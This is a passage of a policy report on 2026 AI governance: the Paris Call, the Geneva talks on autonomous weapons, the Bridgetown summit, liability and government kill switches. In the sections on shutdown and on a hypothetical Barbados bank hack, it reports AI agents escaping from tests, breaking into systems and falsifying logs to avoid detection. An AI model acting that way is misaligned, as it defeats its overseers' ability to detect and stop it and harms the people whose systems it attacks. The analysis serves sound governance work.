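The commitments on incident alerts overlap with the channel that China and the United States are planning, but they include companies from the start. That matters because the developer is usually the first to know that an agent has escaped. The whistleblower channels cover cases in which a company knows about an escape but doesn't report it.

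*Shutdown.* A developer that runs a model on its own servers can interrupt it by cutting off access or switching off the machines. This is much harder once other people have downloaded the model, as they can with many of the models from Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both endorsed the Paris Call. A developer must also notice that something is wrong, which is harder when agents falsify logs, as those that attacked Hugging Face did in July. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk. Each company must therefore judge when the danger justifies using its shutdown mechanism.

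The governments promise to clarify liability for harm caused by AI agents, both to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty, but they have not yet said who should pay. If an American company's agent damaged a hospital's records in Norway, the hospital might not know which country's courts to use, or whether to sue the developer, the firm that deployed the agent or whoever left it unsupervised.

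The Canadian version also contains a joint commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised. How strict the commitment is therefore depends on each country's standards. Where authorities have set demanding ones, as the EU has begun to do, it adds a public promise to an existing duty, but it requires nothing of companies in countries that have no standards.

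The official versions also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the areas that need immediate results. The Canadian text lists only the first three. This may only be a difference between drafts, but verification is the hardest of the four for a company to accept, because someone else would check its work.

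According to ABC Color, the French presidency described the Paris Call as the first declaration to unite commitments by AI companies in support of a coordinated international response. Sixteen companies had made commitments at Seoul in 2024, and the Paris Call credits them with laying the groundwork. The Paris Call is new in that governments and companies signed the same document, whereas at Seoul they had separate texts.

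### Who endorsed it and who only attended

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed the Paris Call on 9 November. All except France had been among the first to support the September call. Four civil society organisations also endorsed the Paris Call: LawZero, led by Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French research institute.

Ten companies endorsed it. Five of them, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had also made the Seoul commitments. The other five were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Fifteen of the twenty companies that eventually joined the Seoul commitments did not endorse it, including Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. By December 2025, Mistral AI had still not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

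Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK sent their leaders to the meeting but did not endorse the text. Neither did the US, whose treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Two of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of the UK, come from countries whose leaders attended without endorsing the text.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports statements from two of the absent governments. Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and repeated his plan to take the subject to the G20. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted countries to exchange more on assessing risks and mentioned the Japanese institute's experience. She also stressed that states might oversee models in different ways, which is in tension with a common framework for managing risk but does not rule out shared tests.

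### Objections that the appeals are too weak or too slow

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The published terms support the complaint. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor penalties in the French presidency's announcement. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the Canadian technology site BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how effective they could be without the United States and China. Macron said that "the commitment of each" participant would guarantee safety, which accurately describes a voluntary arrangement but does not answer CeSIA's complaint. The companies' record since Seoul suggests that such promises have some effect on what developers publish and rather less on what they are willing to give up.

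AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin campaign group that had criticised the Council of Europe convention, objected to the September call for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, cash.ch reported. He said a global agreement would take years, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He argued that the EU and the American government could act immediately by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He said prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

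Spielkamp is right that new negotiations are no excuse for leaving existing law unused. The EU's AI Act already covers the largest models, and several of the governments behind the call have to apply it. The computer-crime laws are less certain to work, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person meant to break in, and a developer whose agent escapes from a test can deny that intent. American enforcement would also depend on an administration that opposes regulating the industry.

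Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, endorsed the call, arguing that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation. Singapore has much less power over a developer abroad whose agent attacks a Singaporean network than over a company that operates in Singapore.

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wanted every country to act at once. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed that week's appeals at the UN but asked for practical measures:

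- licences that companies could obtain only by guaranteeing that a system is safe and controllable, before they develop it and again before they release it;
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- exclusion from national markets for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

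Countries could adopt these rules at home without a treaty. The licensing rule would be severe in practice, since the UN's scientific panel has found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do. A regulator that took the word "guarantee" literally might have to refuse every application for a frontier model.

### What middle powers can bring

Middle powers' strongest means of pressure is probably access to their customers. The EU already sets conditions for companies that want to sell large models there, and a group of countries with the same conditions would be harder for companies to ignore than any one of them. But governments that regulate American technology companies risk retaliation. According to Médias24, Trump threatened a 100 per cent duty on French wine before the Évian summit because France taxes the revenue of large technology companies. Canada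 had given up a similar tax the year before to save its trade talks with Washington.

The United States can also withhold AI models from other countries. The week before the summit closed, the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A threat to keep a model out of the French or Canadian market is weaker if the American government may cut off those markets first.

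Chip-making equipment is a second source of influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. The Netherlands endorsed both appeals, but Japan was not on the first list of the September call and attended the November meeting without endorsing its text. Withholding machines would limit future chip production but not affect data centres already in operation. It would also hurt the exporters and probably bring a strong American response. The September call does not mention chips or the equipment for making them.

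Testing is a more practical contribution. The institutes' network consists largely of middle powers, and their evaluators can work together whether or not their leaders have endorsed the same appeal. Norway launched the September call and endorsed the Paris Call, and the UK joined neither. Three days after the Paris Call, ministers from the two countries still agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK's institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers shared practice on testing and evaluation, knowledge of what advanced systems can do, and more compatible international governance.

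However, an institute can test only what a developer lets it examine. The companies behind the Paris Call have promised access to qualified independent experts, but Google and Meta have made no such promise under this text.

Finally, middle powers have votes at the UN, though not enough on their own. A majority of the 193 members is 97, about three times the number of states behind the September call. Its supporters would therefore need the votes of many countries in the Global South to create the institution they propose. They give those countries a reason to join by promising access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and by saying that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI. But they promise no funding, which the South Centre had requested when the UN Dialogue met in July.

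Macron's June plan is the closest of these initiatives to an agreement among middle powers. He wanted the participating countries' agencies to define standards together and cooperate directly on security and cyber defence. Haydn Belfield's 2024 proposal for an international AI agency goes much further, but it would rely on American export controls, so middle powers could not carry it out alone.

The main objection to a middle-power agreement is that its members host few frontier developers. According to the UN panel, only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the United States and China. Macron described France as one of the few countries outside those two that could compete in frontier models. An agreement among Canada, France, Norway and their partners would directly cover Mistral AI and Cohere, but not the training of models in California or Beijing.

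The objection is less serious for rules on sale and use. Middle powers could agree on the tests a model must pass before hospitals, banks or ministries may buy it, and foreign developers would then have to take the tests or lose those customers. Middle powers could also settle definitions and methods that the United States and China might adopt later. But their own ambitions could get in the way. At Évian, Macron called for better regulation and, in the same remarks, promised to speed up French investment in computing power so that France could catch up within six to twelve months. A government trying to catch up has some of the same reasons to avoid strict rules as the countries ahead of it.

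## Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026: negotiation by consensus

A week after the Paris Call, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The CCW, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties include the United States, China, Russia and India. Seven states had proposed a treaty rather than another political declaration. The UN's Global Dialogue excludes military AI, so it could not have taken up the proposal.

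About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the CCW's consensus rule lets any one party block a decision. On 21 November the conference agreed only to spend two more years developing an "instrument" that may be voluntary.

### What the rules would cover

The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides on each strike. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

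Campaigners want a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban those that are unpredictable and those that target people, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Under the ICRC's approach, an army could still be allowed to send a drone to search a stretch of road for tanks and destroy any it finds, with limits on the search's area and duration, but the drone would be illegal if its software searched for soldiers.

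Opponents reply that international humanitarian law already covers such cases. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. Russia makes this argument, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026). But a commander who does not know what a weapon will hit can hardly weigh the harm to civilians beforehand, so the general duty may be hard to apply without more specific limits.

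### From first discussions to a draft

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

Most governments at the 2021 review conference wanted to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The parties gave the experts a vaguer task instead, and have revised it twice since. The first two versions appear in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025).

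| Decision | The experts' task | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | No commitment |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | No commitment |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus by 2028 | Experts to recommend whether it should be binding |

The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's statement to a United Nations preparatory meeting. The report set out elements of a possible instrument but left open that instrument's legal status.

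Support for negotiating from the draft had grown quickly. Over 40 states were in favour at the start of a week of talks in March, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF, and over 70 by the end, after a group of African states joined them. By September the number was 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

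The experts had also argued about how much to concede for consensus. Austria warned that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage work on the subject for decades. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the United States was confident the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

### Five days in Geneva

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening the negotiations (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). They wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of Guardian reporting. The United States suggested five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

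Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) puts the number at around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that these three did most of the blocking, mainly because they did not want the future instrument to be binding.

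Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept. The Americans also told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. The United States was therefore willing to discuss the subject with China but not to accept a binding treaty.

The positions of several American allies are less clear. Antena 3 lists the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but the same article reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. While Russia blocked the talks, such governments did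 not have to say how much they would accept. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, hinted at this when he said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

On the first morning, Russia blocked the adoption of an agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil society groups. Delegates spent much of the week in private, informal talks. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of states that were not parties to the CCW.

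That evening the delegates had to leave the main hall because technicians needed it for the opening of the world chess championship. They moved to a smaller room, and at one point 15 of them negotiated on a staircase, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The talks ended after four in the morning. The procedural disputes had also stopped the delegates from reviewing how states were applying the CCW itself.

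### What the parties agreed

An earlier draft, seen by the news agency AFP, would have launched negotiations on a protocol that mostly codified existing humanitarian law for autonomous weapons. Some delegations still objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, gave this explanation in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

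The experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028, when they will recommend a legal form for the instrument. It could become a protocol to the CCW, like the existing ones on mines and blinding lasers. Because the experts decide by consensus, a state that opposes the instrument can object first to its contents and later to its legal force.

A state can object to a protocol even though it would bind only the states that accepted it. Russia could let the others adopt one and then decline to join. The consensus rule thus protects a state from duties it does not want and also lets that state stop the others from using the CCW to bind themselves.

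Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of discussion and said diplomacy could still "deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it. She acknowledged in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that the Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open".

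Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay put civilians at risk. Human Rights Watch complained that the parties had not set out the steps for adopting new rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had settled for talking about the weapons for a fourteenth year while others were using them.

The president has a point, because the parties have for the first time told the experts to produce an instrument rather than elements of one. But the 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate", and the parties still have not committed to binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Cyprus Mail that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

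### How willing states banned landmines

The CCW's parties reached a similar impasse over anti-personnel mines in 1996, when they tightened the rules on using them but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they finished the text in less than a year. 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

The Ottawa Treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

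Governments that already wanted a ban led the drafting, and they could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote without the consent of opponents. The United States attended the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

About 160 states are members of the Mine Ban Treaty. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas have never joined. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties worldwide from mines and other explosives left by war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. The treaty does not account for the whole decline, since some wars also ended in those years. By 2024 the number was back above 6,000, partly because of the fighting in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

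Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The Reuters journalist Le Poidevin attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. Russia is not a member and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine, so its neighbours concluded that the ban restricted them but not Russia.

### Could the General Assembly start negotiations?

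A majority in the UN General Assembly could vote to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, as it could for a treaty on frontier AI. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations when it came before the Assembly's First Committee, on which every UN member sits. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

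The support is easily large enough, since even two-thirds of the UN's members would be only 129 states. The Assembly would still have to call a conference, pay for it and let the participants adopt a text by vote. It did this for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It called the conference in 2016 and governments adopted the text in July 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

Governments that vote for negotiations may not take part in them. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to a two-day meeting on autonomous weapons. Officials from only 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until the experts report in 2028. According to a United Nations record from 2023, one delegation had already objected to moving the subject to the Assembly because it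 considered the CCW's expert group the "only and best forum".

The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree. That possibility may be useful even if nobody acts on it yet, because a government that wants to influence the rules without being outvoted has a reason to compromise in the CCW first.

### A treaty without the main producers

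If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, a treaty would not stop them from developing or using autonomous weapons, though existing humanitarian law would still apply to them. If the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also stayed out, the treaty would not cover much of the industry.

A treaty could still reduce demand by stopping its members from buying the prohibited weapons or letting them pass through their territory. Members could also make it a crime to supply the weapons to armed groups and criminal organisations, which the UN's human rights office fears will find them increasingly easy to obtain. Armies that fight alongside members might have to adapt their methods. The landmine ban also affected countries that didn't join. Most of the roughly 50 countries that once made anti-personnel mines have stopped, including some outside the treaty.

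Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban than mines. An inspector can count the mines in a depot, but a drone may look the same whether or not it can choose its own targets, and an army may be able to add that ability with a software update. Treaty members would struggle to verify each other's compliance, and would know even less about armies outside it.

States would also need a reason to stay in a treaty when they felt threatened. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told a meeting in New York in September that rules must assure states that restraint will not undermine their "legitimate security interests" (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A treaty without Russia could hardly give Finland or Poland that assurance.

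## Bridgetown, November 2026: what small states asked for

On 23 November 2026, two days after the autonomous weapons talks ended in Geneva, the UN and the government of Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier AI developer, and it had endorsed none of the declarations from the summit series. The hosts wanted countries that buy AI from abroad to have more say in how to make it safe. The meeting ended with legally non-binding requests for a global framework on AI risks and a fund of about $3 billion.

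### Who came, and why there was no negotiated text

In mid-September a reporter asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres whether the coming General Assembly would be a good moment for a summit on AI. He replied that there was no time to prepare one, but he thought "a serious international summit" made sense at the right moment, provided everybody was on board (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

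Bridgetown only partly fits that description. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reported more than 250 attendees, but that figure does not show how many governments took part. Before the meeting, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) listed ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel among the expected guests. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts, but it is unclear who came from either country. At the Paris summit 21 months earlier, a vice president had represented the United States and a vice premier had represented China.

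Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, helped to organise the summit. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, an interview recorded beforehand, he said that countries would make different choices about AI and that the aim was to make those choices more compatible "without imposing a single model". He called Bridgetown a starting point and hoped governments would act on its ideas in 2027. The meeting also lasted only one day and had no American or Chinese ministers, which made it a poor place to agree on a negotiated text.

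Gill gave two reasons for meeting in Barbados. The first was that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape the response. The second was that the dangers of AI can arise wherever people use it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only from frontier models. The second reason matters to small states because they have authority over the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI in their territory, even if they have none over the companies that develop it.

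### A framework within a year

Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "in the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report citing AFP. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes a milder request from the same day, for members to "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could do without completing one.

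The framework would cover testing, incidents and oversight. Suppose a hospital in Jamaica finds that an AI assistant recommends the wrong dose when patients describe their symptoms in Jamaican Creole. With common terms and comparable tests, health officials in Trinidad could understand the hospital's report and run the same check. The framework would also cover near misses, so the hospital could warn others even if a nurse had caught the mistake. Independent evaluators would examine the most advanced models, so governments would not have to rely on the developers' own assessments.

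Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in Global Issues. In his interview with Goldberg, he added that the framework might help countries decide how to handle risks that remain after testing, for example through insurance.

A framework of this kind cannot oblige a developer to admit an evaluator or report an incident. The developer must agree to do so, or a government must require it by law. It is also unclear who would appoint and pay the independent overseers. Guterres told the summit that AI models must not evolve faster than people's ability to control their safety, but nothing in his outline would slow developers.

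He seems to want stricter rules eventually. At a Reuters conference in New York the following week, he said that rules should apply to AI as they do to toys, aviation or shipping (*AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs*, 2026), fields where rules are compulsory.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to his successor. Mediafax reports that he will advise that person to pay particular attention to the control of AI.

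### What the Call to Action requests

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados closed the summit with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Berliner Zeitung describes it as a political appeal by the hosts without firm financial commitments. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports the Call's main request, more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and several requests from participants.

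| Request at Bridgetown | Who should act | Position after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| A multilateral framework for managing AI risks | UN members, within a year | No text, and no date for negotiations |
| More investment in AI capacity in the Global South | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations | No firm commitments |
| A Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Donors, with about $3 billion in initial pledges | No donors named |
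| Shared regional pools of AI chips | Governments, companies and philanthropies | A proposal |
| An international initiative to keep frontier models under human control | Not specified | Expressions of support |

The last request resembles Norway and Finland's September call. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

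Only the host government is known to have endorsed the Bridgetown text, and Berliner Zeitung found no sign of a commitment from the United States or China. The earlier appeals have more support. The Paris Call had endorsements from six states at its launch and 17 by 20 November, according to Gill, and the September call had nearly twice as many.

### Response teams, testers and languages

High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill took from the World Development Report 2026. When someone attacks a computer network, these teams trace the intrusion, isolate the affected machines and restore services. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have no team. There are more than three times as many high-income economies, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

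The comparison is by income, however, and Barbados is a high-income country whose difficulty is its small size. A small state may have a response team but still lack specialists who can tell whether an intruder was a person or an AI agent. Poor countries need money to hire and train such specialists, while small states may do better to share them with their neighbours.

Testers are also scarce, and Gill said that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere. The institutes' network does not fill the gap, since its founders included only one African state, Kenya, and no Caribbean states. The UN supports a separate network for building AI capacity, with 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). That network is for training and cooperation, so it does not necessarily give governments access to unreleased models.

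The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on capacity. The panel found that AI models perform far worse in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. Most people in Barbados speak Bajan, an English-based creole, as well as English. A bank's chatbot that works well in standard English might misunderstand a customer who reports fraud in Bajan, and a test written in California would probably miss the mistake.

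The brief was more optimistic about improvement. More than 1,000 languages already have the foundations needed to catch up, according to Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the panel. Small states can also test models in local languages better than developers can, because developers often have no staff who speak them. Governments that can show exactly where a model fails can use that evidence in negotiations.

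### Three billion dollars and shared chips

Guterres had already announced the $3 billion target for the capacity fund at the New Delhi summit in February. If the fund reached its target and divided the money equally among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, each would receive about $23 million. That could pay for testers and a response team for some years, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a large data centre. Companies at the summit announced infrastructure spending of more than 80 times the fund's target.

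Shared computing would make a small budget go further. Several countries would pool graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, and their universities and regulators would book time on them. A Caribbean pool could let Barbados test a downloadable model without building its own data centre. It would help less with testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester needs the developer's permission more than chips. The countries would also have to agree on where to put the machines, who gets priority and who pays for the electricity.

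Beyond testing, Mottley called for local infrastructure, more varied data and training for workers, and said inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few wealthy regions, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it had to spread faster in the Global South. Both goals may be sound, though Microsoft also earns money when AI spreads. Faster adoption will widen the safety gap if governments buy systems before they have anyone to test them.

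### An AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados

According to allAfrica, Mottley agreed at the summit that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent in California. The agent escapes from the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, breaks into a bank in Bridgetown and corrupts its records. Customers cannot withdraw money for three days. Several existing rules could apply, though legislators wrote most of them for human intruders.

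| Rule | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Barbadian law on computer misuse | Punish a person who knowingly or recklessly gains unauthorised access | Prosecutors need a responsible person, who is probably abroad |
| Barbadian data protection law | Require the bank to protect personal data and report a breach | It places the duties mainly on the bank |
| The law of negligence | Make a careless developer pay compensation | The bank must prove carelessness, and courts often limit claims for purely financial loss |
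| California's SB 53 | Require the developer to report certain serious incidents | The hack may not qualify if nobody is hurt, and the report goes to California |
| International law between states | Hold a state responsible if it knowingly allows serious harm to another from its territory | Barbados must show what Washington knew, and governments disagree on how the rule applies online |

The bank would probably face the first claims, since its customers have a contract with the bank, not with the developer. It could then try to recover its losses. Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* say that plaintiffs in the United States could sue the company that made a rogue agent, the company that deployed it or the one whose systems it breached, and that a single incident could lead to several claims. This example is simpler because the same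 company made and ran the agent. If a shipping firm had bought the agent and given it too much freedom, the developer and the firm would each have reason to blame the other.

The bank could sue in Barbados, because the damage occurred there. But if the developer had no assets there, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and that court would apply its own state's law. Suing in California would avoid this step but could cost more than a small bank can afford. If the bank was a customer of the developer, their contract might cap the damages or specify which court must hear the dispute.

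None of the international agreements on AI would help much. Barbados cannot yet join the Council of Europe convention, and the Paris Call leaves open who should pay. Companies have not settled that question either. At the Reuters conference, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the question to asking whether computer manufacturers should be liable when people use their machines to cause harm. The comparison fits a customer who misuses a model better than an agent that escapes from its developer.

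### Could the government shut it off?

Mottley said her kill switch "has to be a condition of the sale." This is technically simple for a system that her government buys as an online service. The contract would require the developer to cut off access when Barbados asked.

The switch would not stop the agent in the example. Barbados did not buy that agent, and blocking Barbadians from using the developer's models would leave it running in California. The government would have to ask the developer or the American authorities to shut it down. The bank could disconnect its own network, but this would halt payments. A downloaded copy would be even harder to stop. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that a remote shutdown requires access to the device and fails if its user has disabled the mechanism.

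In June, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The company could not separate American users from others, so it had to disable the models for everyone, which showed how far a government's power over its own companies can reach. The order rested on export controls, which help countries that sell technology but not those, like Barbados, that buy it. Barbados would need its own law or contracts, and would still be exposed to an American decision to switch off a system it wanted to keep.

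Larger regulators are also undecided. The Bank of England is still exploring whether markets need switches to halt trading when faulty AI models cause a crisis, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

Barbados also has little bargaining power, because a company can refuse its terms and lose few customers. President Macron told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. If large markets also required a shutdown clause, developers would have to build the mechanism anyway, and small states could ask for the same terms.

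### Attendance and influence

Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That figure is probably too high, since at least 60 of the countries there had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but many were certainly new to these discussions. Leaders are also paying more attention to AI. Gill counted 135 countries that mentioned it in their September speeches to the General Assembly, up from about 50 the year before.

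A country with a seat at a meeting can speak, but to influence the result it usually has to be there while others draft the text, and to offer or withhold something they want. Natorski found that few states manage to take part continuously. A delegation that arrived only for the final decision on the UN Dialogue, for example, would have been too late to defend the declaration that negotiators had dropped from the draft.

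A foreign ministry with few diplomats will find the 2027 calendar difficult. Gill wants governments to take the Bridgetown ideas to the UN Dialogue in New York in May, the Geneva summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Barbados has the right to speak in New York, but neither it nor its regional organisation, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), is a member of the G20.

Climate negotiations offer a longer record of what small states can achieve. In 1991, island states first asked for an international scheme to cover losses from rising seas, and governments agreed to a fund for loss and damage in 2022. At the closing press conference, Mottley complained that this fund had given Nepal only $20 million after a disaster. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), an automated check of the speakers' claims, found a second grant of the same size, but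 it also found that the first covered less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of recovery from August's floods. The island states' persistence won them a fund, but other governments still decide how much money it has, and the same could happen with the AI fund.

A reporter asked Guterres and Mottley whether small states needed enforceable rules on AI, given that the framework did not yet exist and would not be binding. Guterres spoke about the UN climate conference in Antalya, which had collapsed the day before, and blamed the fossil fuel industry for pressing governments not to act. Mottley mentioned the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries that Barbados chairs. If all 77 voted together, a General Assembly resolution would be about twenty votes short of a majority, but the group formed around climate change and would first need to agree on a position on AI.

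CARICOM is an easier place to start. Its leaders have agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI. The commission could draft the shutdown and liability clauses that Mottley wants, and all the region's governments could use them when they buy AI systems.

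## Why wide membership and strict rules are hard to combine

The Bridgetown summit, like most of the large AI meetings before it, ended with a non-binding text. The only legally binding AI treaty came from a smaller group, which weakened the wording to get the United States to sign. Political scientists describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which agreements that include more states tend to require less of them. They disagree about how general this trade-off is and whether good design can avoid it.

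*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires cutting pollution by a fifth is shallow if factories were already about to make the same cut.

### Why high compliance may mean little

States keep most of their treaties, and one group of scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, concludes from this that penalties are largely unnecessary. In their view, governments break rules mainly because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. They therefore expect better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency to solve most problems.

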